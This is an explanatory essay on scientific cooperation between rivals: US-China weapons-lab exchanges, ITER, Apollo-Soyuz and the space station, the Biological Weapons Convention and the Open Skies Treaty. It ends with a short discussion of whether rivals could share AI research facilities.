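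The programme with China reached parts of the Chinese system that diplomats could not. In August 1997, eighteen scientists travelled to Beijing for a workshop on controlling exports of nuclear technology. The American embassy valued the workshop as the only access to the military side of China's nuclear industry.

The main project was a demonstration in July 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, outside Beijing. It showed how to protect and account for nuclear material in a vault. The Chinese provided the building, the material and the instruments for measuring it, while the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software.

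China was cautious about other subjects. In 1996, the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic waves from mining explosions, which would make it easier to recognise nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests declined because it feared revealing information others could use to work out the yields of past explosions. By late 1998, the programme's joint steering committee was planning seismic work with the same institute.

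The Americans took precautions too. Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist responsible for Chinese affairs, describes them in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (1999), a Stanford critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues. Several government agencies approved each topic in advance. Chinese visitors could not enter areas where staff did classified work, except for courtesy visits to the director's office. Counterintelligence officers briefed American scientists before trips to China and questioned them afterwards.

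### The Cox committee's charges

The House of Representatives set up the committee, under Christopher Cox, in June 1998 to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee turned to nuclear weapons only that October. *China's Technology Acquisitions*, by the Congressional Research Service, records that members of both parties approved the classified report unanimously in December and that the committee published a declassified version in May 1999.

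The committee alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on long-range missiles. It said the thefts had saved China years of work and would help it build smaller warheads for mobile missiles. It also argued that the exchanges gave China opportunities to question American weapons scientists and recruit them as spies.

Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents, reviewed the charges for the Stanford critique. He pointed out that the published report detailed only two of the seven warheads. The report also wrongly stated that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. Panofsky doubted that China, which had stopped nuclear testing in 1996, could deploy a new warhead based on stolen information without testing it. Another contributor counted only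 35 pages on nuclear weapons in a report of about 900.

The critics had a stake in the dispute, since Di Capua worked at Livermore and Michael May, who edited the critique, had once directed it. But an assessment by American intelligence agencies in April 1999 supported their doubts about the size of the loss. The agencies concluded that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W88, the most advanced American submarine warhead, and that this had "probably accelerated" Chinese work on future weapons. However, China had also learned from publications, contacts with scientists and its own research, and the agencies could not determine how much each source had contributed, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*. A panel of outside experts endorsed the assessment,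 according to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999).

The argument about Chinese warheads continues. According to the Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026), Hui Zhang's history of them draws on accounts by Chinese weapons scientists and covers a campaign, begun in the late 1970s, to build a second generation of weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, maintains that two newer Chinese warheads are probably adapted from American designs.

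### Did the exchanges leak secrets?

Espionage could have taken place without the exchanges, and the best-documented loss, of information about the W88 warhead, probably did. The main evidence of that loss was a Chinese document that an informant gave the CIA in 1995, and the laboratories held their first joint workshops with the Chinese only in the 1996 fiscal year. The committee also dated the first theft of neutron bomb designs to the late 1970s.

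The committee described one leak during a laboratory exchange. Chinese scientists pressed an American visitor for the solution to a problem related to nuclear weapons. The visitor offered an analogy instead, and immediately realised that it had revealed too much. The published account does not date the incident, so it may have happened during the looser contacts of the 1980s.

It also discussed Peter Lee, an American physicist who pleaded guilty to giving Chinese scientists classified information in 1985, nine years before the new programme began. Lee also admitted that in 1997 he had passed on secret research on detecting submarines, but by then he was working for a private contractor.

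Some uncertainty remains, because the committee reported a theft from an American weapons laboratory in the mid-1990s but could not publish the details. It also said that its classified report contained further examples of leaks from exchanges. A senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that experts did not know whether China had acquired secret documents or picked up information that American scientists let slip at conferences. Di Capua insists that the programme's discussions never came close to anything useful for Chinese weapons. No published evidence contradicts him, but he could hardly know about every private conversation.

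China began to withdraw in February 1999, after the committee's first conclusions became public and three months before the declassified report appeared. The seismic institute said that joint work would have to wait for a better time. Sha Zukang, a senior Chinese arms control official, cancelled a visit to Sandia, saying that having a Chinese official at an American weapons laboratory would inflame passions further.

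### Why the Russian programme lasted longer

The charge of espionage triggered the end of the Chinese programme but cannot fully explain it. Johnston and colleagues complained in 1999 that the new security measures were also hampering the laboratories' work with Russia, yet that work continued for another 15 years.

The most convincing explanation is urgency. Hecker could not get permission to work with Soviet scientists in 1990, although proposals already existed, but got it once the Soviet state was collapsing. In 1999, stopping the Russian work would have left hundreds of tonnes of material poorly protected, while stopping the Chinese work meant losing some promising plans. Urgency also fits the end of the Russian programme, which Moscow abandoned after most of the equipment was in place.

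The Chinese programme was the more equal of the two, since each side paid its own way, but it ended first. The Russian programme depended on American money, which Russia badly needed in the 1990s. That dependence later became humiliating and gave Russian leaders a reason to leave.

Political support also mattered. Congress had funded the Russian work year after year, and it involved thousands of people. The Chinese exchanges had no formal agreement between the two governments, and the State Department had worried from the start that the public would think the United States was helping China's weapons programme. The careful approval system could reduce the risk of a leak, but much of it was invisible to outsiders, so it did little to answer a public accusation.

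Work on guarding nuclear material in China resumed. In 2005, the United States and China held another joint demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, at a cost of $6 million, according to TerraDaily's *US Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005). By then, the attacks of September 2001 had made Americans more afraid of nuclear terrorism, and the Chinese partners were civilian nuclear agencies. But Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that Hui Zhang was still calling for the exchanges between the weapons laboratories to restart, beginning with less sensitive subjects.

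## The space station and the fusion reactor

Fear of unsecured plutonium brought the American and Russian weapons laboratories together. In fusion energy and human spaceflight, rivals cooperated less out of fear than to save money on very expensive machines and to learn what the other side knew.

### How fusion research became public

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, such as those of hydrogen, into heavier ones and releases energy. It powers the Sun and gives hydrogen bombs much of their force. To produce electricity this way, physicists have to heat hydrogen to roughly 100 million degrees. At that temperature the hydrogen is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into electrons and nuclei. A plasma this hot must not touch a solid wall, so many designs hold it in place with magnetic fields.

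Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov worked out the Soviet approach to controlled fusion in 1950, while they were developing thermonuclear weapons at Sarov. Lyman Spitzer began a secret American project at Princeton the following year. Stix (1998), in *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton*, recalls that Spitzer gave a young colleague, Martin Kruskal, a mathematical problem without telling him what it was for, because Kruskal was still waiting for his security clearance. In January 1952, Spitzer also described and rejected the basic idea of the tokamak, the machine that later made the Soviet programme famous.

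The Soviet Union moved first to end the secrecy around fusion research. Igor Kurchatov, who led its nuclear programme, lectured on the subject at the British research centre at Harwell in April 1956. Two years later, scientists from several countries presented 105 papers at a United Nations conference in Geneva and found that they had been doing much the same research. Smirnov (2009), in *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990*, concludes that the secrecy had been unnecessary because magnetic fusion machines had no potential use in defence.

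Fusion research did have a possible military use. Smirnov also mentions that Tamm and Sakharov's group expected a reactor could make 100 grams of tritium or 8 kilograms of uranium-233 a day. Tritium increases the power of nuclear warheads, and 8 kilograms of uranium-233 is about enough for a bomb. But the reactor existed only on paper, and both countries already had easier ways to make bomb material, so neither gave up a military advantage by publishing.

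### A British thermometer in Moscow

The Soviet machine was the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel. Coils around the vessel produce one magnetic field, an electric current through the plasma produces another, and the combined field spirals around the doughnut and holds the plasma in. In August 1968, a team from Moscow's Kurchatov Institute presented results from its T-3 tokamak at a conference in Novosibirsk. According to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, the team reported a temperature of 10 million degrees and said the plasma kept its heat for more than 10 milliseconds, ten times as long as in any other fusion machine.

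Many physicists thought this impossible. Experiments elsewhere had followed a rule named after the physicist David Bohm:

confinement time ∝ B / T

Here B is the magnetic field strength and T is the electron temperature, so a plasma twice as hot should lose its heat twice as fast. T-3 did 30 times better than the rule predicted, and by the following spring the Soviet team had raised this to 100 times, according to Tuck and Lubkin's *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research*. Physicists generally believed that a power reactor would need to do 100 to 1,000 times better than the rule.

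Spitzer did not trust the Soviet temperatures. The Soviet team had worked them out partly from the plasma's effect on the magnetic field, and a small number of very fast electrons could have had the same effect in a much cooler plasma. Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet programme, responded by inviting Bas Pease, the director of Britain's Culham laboratory, to send people to check. Five men from Culham arrived in the spring of 1969 with 5 tonnes of equipment. The trip needed top-level clearance, according to UKAEA's *Mission to Moscow*. The Soviet hosts let the visitors open up the T-3 vessel to fit the windows their laser needed.

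Their thermometer used the fact that electrons scatter light. Dooley (2013), in *A thermometer that goes to 200 million degrees*, compares it to a police speed camera. Light that bounces off an electron moving towards the detector shifts towards blue, and light from one moving away shifts towards red. A laser beam starts with a single pure colour, so after scattering from a crowd of electrons it comes out as a band of colours. Hotter electrons move faster and produce a wider band. For light scattered at a right angle, the typical shift in wavelength is

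Δλ = λ × √(2kT / mc²)

where λ is the laser's wavelength, kT is the temperature expressed as an energy, and mc² is the energy equivalent of an electron's mass, 511 kiloelectronvolts (keV). With red light of 694 nanometres from a ruby laser, electrons at 1 keV, or 11.6 million degrees, spread the colour by about 43 nanometres either way. Electrons a tenth as hot spread it by only 14. A few very fast electrons could not imitate this, because they would add faint edges to the band without widening the rest of it.

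By early August the team had measured 88 bursts of plasma, most of them at around 10 million degrees. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3*, published in *Nature* in 1969, reported electron temperatures of 100 electronvolts to 1 keV, which agreed with other methods wherever a direct comparison was possible. This settled the temperature of the electrons, but not of the nuclei, which do the fusing and are too heavy to scatter laser light well. Soviet measurements put the nuclei at only about 5 million degrees.

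Princeton converted its largest machine into a tokamak in 1969, and within six months it had matched T-3. Laboratories in France, Germany and Japan also adopted the design. Physics Today's *US Fusion Experimenters Want to Try Tokomaks Now* (1969) reported in July, before the British team had finished its work, that Princeton and four other American institutions were already proposing tokamaks. Artsimovich had just toured the United States and talked about his results. The British visit usually gets the credit for the spread of tokamaks, but its measurement probably mattered most for answering those who still doubted his results.

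Artsimovich had advised the Americans to wait a year or two. He thought countries should specialise, with the Soviets working on tokamaks and other countries on other designs. Instead, tokamaks became the main line of research almost everywhere, so researchers in the leading programmes all came to want the same next machine.

### ITER

The fusion reactor was going to be too expensive for most budgets. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed in 1973 to cooperate on fusion, and scientists from several countries later met in Vienna a few times a year to plan a reactor called INTOR. According to ITER (2025), the group never reached the design phase.

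Evgeny Velikhov, who would bring American seismologists to Kazakhstan in 1986, ran the Soviet fusion programme and saw that foreign interest could help it. Gorbachev wanted to ease tensions by cooperating in a field with no military implications. At the Geneva summit in November 1985, he and Ronald Reagan called for the widest practicable cooperation on fusion, in the last of the 13 points in their joint statement.

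Some American officials feared that cooperating on fusion would hand the Soviets the secrets of "Star Wars", Reagan's planned missile defence, according to ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna*. Charles Newstead, a fusion physicist at the State Department, recalled shouting matches about it in the White House Situation Room. Michael Roberts, who led the American fusion delegation, said he had heard that Reagan wanted American and Soviet engineers to spend time living and working together (Degitz, 2015, *Michael Roberts*).

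Europe and Japan joined in 1986, and the partners chose the name ITER in 1987. The United States withdrew in 1998 over concerns about cost and management (AIP, 2006). It rejoined in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined, and India followed in 2005. The seven members signed their agreement in November 2006 and began building the reactor in southern France in 2010.

Europe, the host, pays 45.6% of the construction costs, and the other six members pay 9.1% each. Every member receives all the scientific results and intellectual property, according to ITER, so China, Russia and the United States each get all the findings for about an eleventh of the construction cost. The relative gains that worried Grieco are small here because the members all learn the same things.

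ITER's members make about nine-tenths of their contributions in finished parts and buildings instead of cash. This keeps most of the money at home and teaches each country's companies to make fusion equipment. By the end of 2023, the American part of the project had sent more than $900 million to industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025).

Dividing the work this way has also slowed it down, since one member's late or faulty part can hold up all the others. The Congressional Research Service lists the number of partners, the difficulty of the engineering, poor management and the pandemic among the causes of delay. Nuclear Engineering International reports that meeting the old target of a first plasma in 2025 would have meant running a machine with known defects. The managers also changed the vessel's lining from beryllium to tungsten, which added about $1 billion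 to the cost.

Under the plan announced in July 2024, ITER will start operating in 2034 and begin full fusion experiments in 2039, at an extra cost of €5 billion, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The Congressional Research Service gives two conflicting accounts of how the total cost has grown. In one it has doubled from $10 billion, and in the other it has risen from about $18 billion to about $32 billion in 2023 dollars.

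Construction has since picked up. In July 2026, workers lowered the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core into place, almost six months early, and ITER (2026) expects to install the last by mid-2027. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reported in October that the final piece of the steel vessel had reached the site in the autumn.

Russia is still a full member of ITER. Its equipment was arriving in late 2025, and in June 2026 the governing council, on which all seven members sit, again promised its support for the project, according to ITER (2026). No member has left over the invasion of Ukraine, although Britain left the project because of Brexit.

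Companies may yet overtake ITER. At least 45 were working on commercial fusion in 2024, and 89% of those surveyed expected fusion to supply electricity to the grid before 2040. These dates are probably optimistic, since the companies need to impress investors. But ITER's members will find it harder to share everything once fusion is a product they can sell.

### Apollo–Soyuz

Cooperation in space was more delicate, because the rockets that carried crews had been developed from missiles. In May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed that an American Apollo spacecraft would dock with a Soviet Soyuz three years later. Both countries docked spacecraft by fitting a probe on one into a cone on the other, but their designs were incompatible.

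Engineers from the two countries designed a new mechanism with two matching halves. Each half had a ring with three petal-shaped guide plates. One craft pushed its ring forward, and its petals slid between those of the other craft until latches caught. The ring then pulled the two craft together until hooks closed around an airtight seal. Either craft could take the active role. The engineers had to agree on the shapes and forces only where the halves met, and each country built the rest its own way. The American half cushioned the impact with hydraulic shock absorbers, and the Soviet half used an electromechanical system.

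The two spacecraft also had different atmospheres. Apollo carried pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air at full pressure. A cosmonaut who moved directly from Soyuz to Apollo could have suffered from the bends, as divers do when they surface too fast. The Americans built an airlock to connect the craft, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz to shorten the time crews had to spend in the airlock.

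For the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to tell the other about anything that might kill the visiting crew, but neither had to explain how its rockets worked. Soviet engineers explained how a faulty valve had let the air out of Soyuz 11 in 1971 and killed three cosmonauts. They also showed the American crew the launch site at Baikonur, and Soviet television broadcast a launch live for the first time.

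The Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft docked on 17 July 1975, and the crews visited each other for two days. Plans for another joint flight faded as relations worsened. The next docking was 20 years later, between an American space shuttle and the Russian station Mir, and it used a mechanism derived from the 1975 one. Apollo–Soyuz had not made either country dependent on the other, so each could let the cooperation lapse without harm to itself.

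### The International Space Station

Reagan ordered an American space station in 1984, with Europe, Japan and Canada as partners, but it ran so far over budget that in June 1993 it survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote. Later that year the partners invited Russia to join. Russia had long experience of keeping crews in orbit but very little money. Bucknall and colleagues use the station as an example of pooling, but danger was also a motive, as it was in the nuclear laboratories. Washington wanted Russian rocket engineers to have work at home and Moscow to stop selling missile-related technology abroad.

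The station's first module, which Russia built and the United States paid for, was launched in 1998. Crews have lived on the station since November 2000. The Russian section has the main engines, which raise the orbit as the station slowly sinks. The American section supplies most of the electricity and has the gyroscopes that keep the station pointing the right way without burning fuel. Between the shuttle's retirement in 2011 and the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Dragon capsule in 2020, astronauts could reach the station only on a Russian Soyuz.

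After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but made an exception for the station. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of space, suggested that the Americans reach it by trampoline, but Russia stayed in the partnership. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Rogozin was running its space agency, and he asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. A month later an American astronaut came home in a Soyuz as planned. That July the two agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members, so that both countries would still have someone aboard if either's spacecraft were grounded.

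Europe, by contrast, gave up a joint mission with Russia that year to land a rover on Mars. The partners and the war were the same, but Europe could postpone the rover and find other help, while the station's crew had to be kept alive. This is good evidence that dependence held the station together. It was not the whole reason, because the Americans had Dragon by then and have since used visiting cargo craft to raise the station's orbit. Russia, however, has no other station to go to.

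In 2023, Russia agreed to keep operating the International Space Station until 2028. The other partners had committed to 2030. In 2024, NASA hired SpaceX to build the craft that will steer the station into the ocean.

### China and the Wolf Amendment

China was never a partner in the station. In 2011, Frank Wolf, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, added a clause to a spending law that barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with China or Chinese-owned companies without specific permission from Congress. Congress has kept renewing the ban, though later versions allow exceptions if NASA consults the FBI and then certifies to Congress that no sensitive technology will leak. The ban does not cover projects involving many countries.

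Supporters of the ban point out that the Chinese military runs the country's crewed space programme. Guiding one spacecraft to another takes much the same skill as approaching an enemy satellite, and China had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007. When the ban became law in April 2011, China had also never docked two spacecraft, so it had far more to learn from NASA than the reverse. The ban presumably kept some American knowledge from China, but nobody can measure how much, because the joint projects never took place. China could also get technology elsewhere. It had bought Soyuz technology from Russia in the 1990s, and its docking mechanism closely resembles the Russian one.

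China's leaders made a space station the goal of their crewed programme in 1992, and the government gave the project its final approval in 2010, a year before the ban. China launched the core of the station, Tiangong, in 2021, completed its three modules in 2022 and has kept crews there ever since. Critics argue that by shutting China out, the United States pushed it into building its own station, over which Washington has no influence. Exclusion may have made China spend more or hurry, but China had already decided to build the station.

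In fusion, by contrast, China was included. Smirnov notes that the Soviet T-7, the first large tokamak with superconducting magnets, went to China after the Soviet experiments ended. China has been in ITER since 2003, but it still built a strong fusion programme of its own, and in November 2025 it launched an international one. China seems to build its own machines whether or not others include it in theirs. In fusion, though, the other ITER members also share in a joint project and its results.

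### Could rivals pool AI research this way?

Different countries could build parts of the space station and the fusion reactor at home. The partners had to agree on little more than how the parts fitted together, and neither machine was useful as a weapon. Rocketry was the sensitive part of the station, but Russia and the United States already had their own rockets, so neither had to show the other how to build them.

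Members of a large shared AI research facility could probably establish a common interface, since software from many countries already works together. They could also divide some of the work, with one supplying chips, for example, and others electricity, data or tests. The trained model is much harder to divide. Russia would lose the use of the space station if it took the engines home, but a member that copied the model weights could leave with everything the partners had made. The mutual dependence that has kept the station going would therefore end once the model was trained.

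Such a facility would also be harder to share than fusion research, which was militarily harmless. Governments could publish their fusion research in 1958 because a useful reactor was decades away, but an advanced AI model can help with hacking and weapons research as soon as it is trained. Rivals might still share a facility that only tested models for dangerous behaviour, if each kept its model weights in its own country, but they would then share much less of the cost.

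## The biological weapons ban and the Open Skies Treaty

When a government says it has given up a weapon or is not preparing an attack, its rivals may be unable to verify the claim. Two agreements that grew out of the Cold War took opposite approaches to this problem, and both broke down. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union built a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members photograph one another's territory from the air, and they made more than 1,500 such flights before the United States and Russia left.

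### A ban without inspections

The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because legality depends on purpose, a laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

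In 1973, a year after signing the ban, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that researched, developed and produced biological weapons. David Kelly, a British scientist who later helped inspect its laboratories, describes it in detail in the *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London group that promotes verification. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, and the whole Soviet biological weapons programme about twice as many. These are one defector's estimates, and Russia has never opened the military part of the programme to outsiders.

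In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten infected meat. Anthrax does spread this way, and when Soviet doctors presented the explanation in the United States in 1988, some American scientists found it plausible. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. American and Russian researchers then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant shortly before the outbreak.

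Western governments had suspected a weapons programme since the outbreak but took no joint action. Satellites that could count missile silos could not show what a laboratory was growing. In late 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's account, and Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit.

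### The visits

The experts visited four institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations beforehand over the choice of sites, the duration of the visits and even vaccinations had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials closed the most important laboratories and said they were under quarantine. At another, technical staff said they were working with smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. The visitors saw enough to confirm much of Pasechnik's account but, according to Kelly, found no "smoking gun".

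That December, a Soviet team visited four American sites and found old bunkers and derelict equipment from before 1969. The team claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons programme in reserve. Alibekov, who was on the team, later wrote that the trip had convinced him there was no such programme. An honest inspection can therefore persuade an inspector without changing what his government says.

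In September 1992, the United States, Britain and Russia set more formal terms for the visits in what became known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said it had ended its offensive research. According to an American statement kept by the research group FAS, it had also halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research budget by 30%. Russia promised access to any non-military biological site at any time, and the three governments would work out how to visit military ones. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the visits to military sites were to include unlimited access, samples, interviews and recordings.

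Much of this never happened. By early 1994, American and British experts had visited five Russian sites, all non-military, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1994). Rules agreed in 1993 restricted sampling and recording even at these sites. Each round of visits covered four sites. Some adjoined other suspicious buildings that legally belonged to someone else, and Russia would open those buildings only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. At three of the sites, the visitors still found equipment and buildings that made little sense for the work supposedly done there.

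The Russians demanded visits in return. In early 1994 they went to two plants of the drug company Pfizer, an American animal disease centre and Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool that they suspected of making anthrax. Evans, which had packaged an anthrax vaccine for British troops, showed the Russians around without much difficulty. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it let them in.

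Kelly thinks reciprocity kept the process going but also weakened it. The United States and Britain wanted to investigate a suspected violation, but because Russia had equal rights of inspection, they had to spend time answering its counter-accusations. In April 1994, they gave a confidential account of their own past programmes. Russia did not give its account until October, and it fell well short of what they had expected. Russia also refused to let them see military sites. The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister, which the United States never answered.

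By then, Washington and Moscow were also working together to protect Russian plutonium, and Kelly writes that the biological dispute had to compete with other sensitive issues that were easier to resolve. The visits still helped bring about Yeltsin's public admission that the Soviet Union had cheated, and led the Russians to dismantle some equipment. Several laboratories also switched to civilian work, though partly because they needed the money.

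### Why laboratories are hard to inspect

A nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium and compare the result with the records, but this does not work with microbes because they multiply. A laboratory can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and grow it again from a tiny sample after they leave. Its equipment is also weak evidence of a weapons program, since drug companies use similar machines to make vaccines and antibiotics. Inspectors therefore have to judge whether a laboratory's size, safety measures and equipment make sense for the work it says it does.

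Innocent laboratories also give inspectors reasons for suspicion. A company may refuse to open a room because it contains a new drug, and an army may hide its vaccine work so that enemies do not learn which germs its soldiers are protected against. Suppose 5 of a country's 1,000 suitable laboratories work on weapons. If inspectors recognise 90% of the illegal laboratories and wrongly suspect 5% of the legal ones, they will suspect about 54, of which about 50 are innocent. To find the guilty ones, they would have to inspect all 54 much more closely.

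The defectors Pasechnik and Alibekov were valuable because they told the inspectors where to look and which explanations were false, but inspectors cannot count on having a defector to help them.

### The protocol of 2001

From 1995 to 2001, members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and admit inspectors. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheat and would put trade secrets and biological defence work at risk. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, they were arguing that the inspections would provide too little transparency to verify compliance but would still threaten security.

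Kelly reports that the Russian visits to Pfizer had alarmed the whole American drug industry, which contributed to the rejection. The government had secrets too. That September, the New York Times revealed American biological defence research that came close to the limits of the convention. Diplomats told Jenni Rissanen, another contributor to the yearbook, that the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations. Inspectors might well have asked about it, though none of this shows that the work was illegal.

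The American proposals that followed relied on national criminal laws and voluntary procedures for answering suspicions. Rissanen objected that a country under investigation would keep control of the area in question. Her objection is strong, given how Soviet officials had used their control over access in 1991. But the protocol's defenders also had to explain how its inspectors would do better than the American and British teams, which had only partly succeeded even with two defectors to guide them.

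The lack of inspectors also makes it hard to clear an innocent country. In 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of violating the convention. Members held a special meeting in September but did not agree on whether the charges had merit, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022). The Security Council then voted down a Russian proposal for an investigation. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the convention will eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but do not expect it to get them soon.

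### How an Open Skies flight worked

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, so that neither would fear a surprise attack. Moscow called it a plan for spying and refused. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiations the following year. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved by March 1992, when the United States, Russia and 22 other countries signed the Open Skies Treaty. The treaty did not take effect until 2002 because the Russian parliament long regarded it as a tool for espionage.

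The treaty limits no weapons. It lets each member see whether another is massing forces or moving equipment, and no area is off limits. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* sets out the steps:

1. The visitors give at least 72 hours' notice before they arrive.
2. Within 24 hours, the host replies and says whether they may use their own aircraft or must use one that it supplies.
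3. The visitors hand over a flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. The host can ask for changes only for safety or practical reasons.
4. The visitors have to finish within 96 hours of arriving.

Before the flight, the host's specialists also check that the aircraft is unarmed and carries only the agreed sensors. Personnel from both sides fly together. The host gets a copy of everything the sensors record, and any other member can buy one.

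The treaty limits cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, heat sensors to 50 centimetres and radar to 3 metres. Ernst Britting and Hartwig Spitzer explain in the VERTIC yearbook that at this resolution an analyst can recognise a tank or an aircraft but cannot study its design. Cameras show finer detail from lower altitudes, so each one has a minimum altitude. A camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 3,000 metres would resolve 15 centimetres from half that height, so the crew may not use it below 3,000 metres. Experts from all member states can examine an aircraft and its sensors before it enters service.

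These limits work like the information barrier in the Trilateral Initiative, although they let through far more. The host knows in advance the most that visitors can learn and does not have to trust them to look away.

Each country has to accept a yearly quota of flights, based largely on its size. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 2 for Portugal. No country could use more than half of another's quota, so the United States could make at most 21 flights a year over Russia and Belarus. It made 12 over Russia in 2009. Russia says it flew 646 missions in all and accepted 449, according to China Daily's *Russia officially withdraws from Open Skies Treaty* (2021).

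The flights sometimes revealed important things. On a trial flight in 1995, a German and Russian team photographed huge numbers of weapons in Siberia. Moscow had moved them there from European Russia shortly before it agreed to limit its forces in Europe. But US satellites could photograph as much or more, so the flights mattered most to smaller US allies, which lacked such satellites and could show the flight images openly.

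### The complaints and the withdrawals

*ELN Live Brief on the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Shah, 2020) lists three main complaints that the United States had about Russia by 2020. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It kept aircraft 10 kilometres away from its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it treats as independent states. In September 2019, it refused to let an American and Canadian flight pass over a large military exercise.

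Russia listed five complaints. It said the Americans had provided too few airfields for a Russian aircraft to reach the country safely, and had cancelled overnight rest stops for its crews. They limited flights over Hawaii to 900 kilometres, when by Russia's calculation the treaty allowed at least 1,160. They also restricted flights over the Aleutian Islands and the altitudes at which Russian aircraft could fly.

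The United States imposed some of its restrictions in retaliation for Russia's, much as in Axelrod's Tit for Tat. In early 2020 the retaliation seemed to be working. Russia had just allowed a flight near Kaliningrad and said it would be more willing to let aircraft observe its exercises, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), an article in an American law journal. But changing the flight rules could not resolve the disputes over who owned Crimea and whether Abkhazia was a country.

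Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the American withdrawal in May 2020, and it took effect that November. Pompeo also accused Russia of using its flights to choose targets for a possible attack. The public evidence for this was thin, and the treaty does not forbid using flights this way. By 2016, the Pentagon was already worried about Russian plans to upgrade sensors (Congressional Research Service, 2016). Twelve European governments shared the concern about Russian violations but regretted the withdrawal and said the treaty still worked. The administration ignored a law that required it to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal.

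Russia could no longer fly over the United States, while America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass their images to Washington. Moscow demanded written guarantees that the allies would not share the images and would let it photograph American bases in Europe. It also stopped its own flights and introduced quarantine rules that made foreign ones almost impossible, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Russia left the treaty on 18 December 2021, after failing to get the guarantees. It invaded Ukraine two months later and may have welcomed having fewer observers overhead, but it had begun the process of leaving in January 2021.

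The area open to flights shrank by about 80%, according to TASS's *Zone of Treaty on Open Skies will decline by 80%* (2021). The other members have continued the flights. RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* reported that Bosnia's defence ministry had announced a Romanian-led flight over the country for September 2026. But the treaty no longer lets rivals observe each other, since nearly all the remaining members are NATO allies or their partners.

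### What the technology explains

Jane Vaynman, who helped develop the theory of the transparency–security trade-off, has since examined which technologies make it worse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies each technology by how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and they will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely integrated. The table gives the expected results, with examples from the paper's 24 technologies.

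| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Close inspection needed but tolerable: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Agreements possible if inspections are limited: aircraft, warships | "Dead zone", where agreements fail: cyber weapons, recent drones |

Vaynman and Volpe place biological technology since 1953 in the dead zone. Biological weapons have few military uses, but biotechnology is part of many industries. Pfizer's reaction is what their theory would predict. They count the convention as only moderate support for the theory because states did reach an agreement, though it lacked verification.

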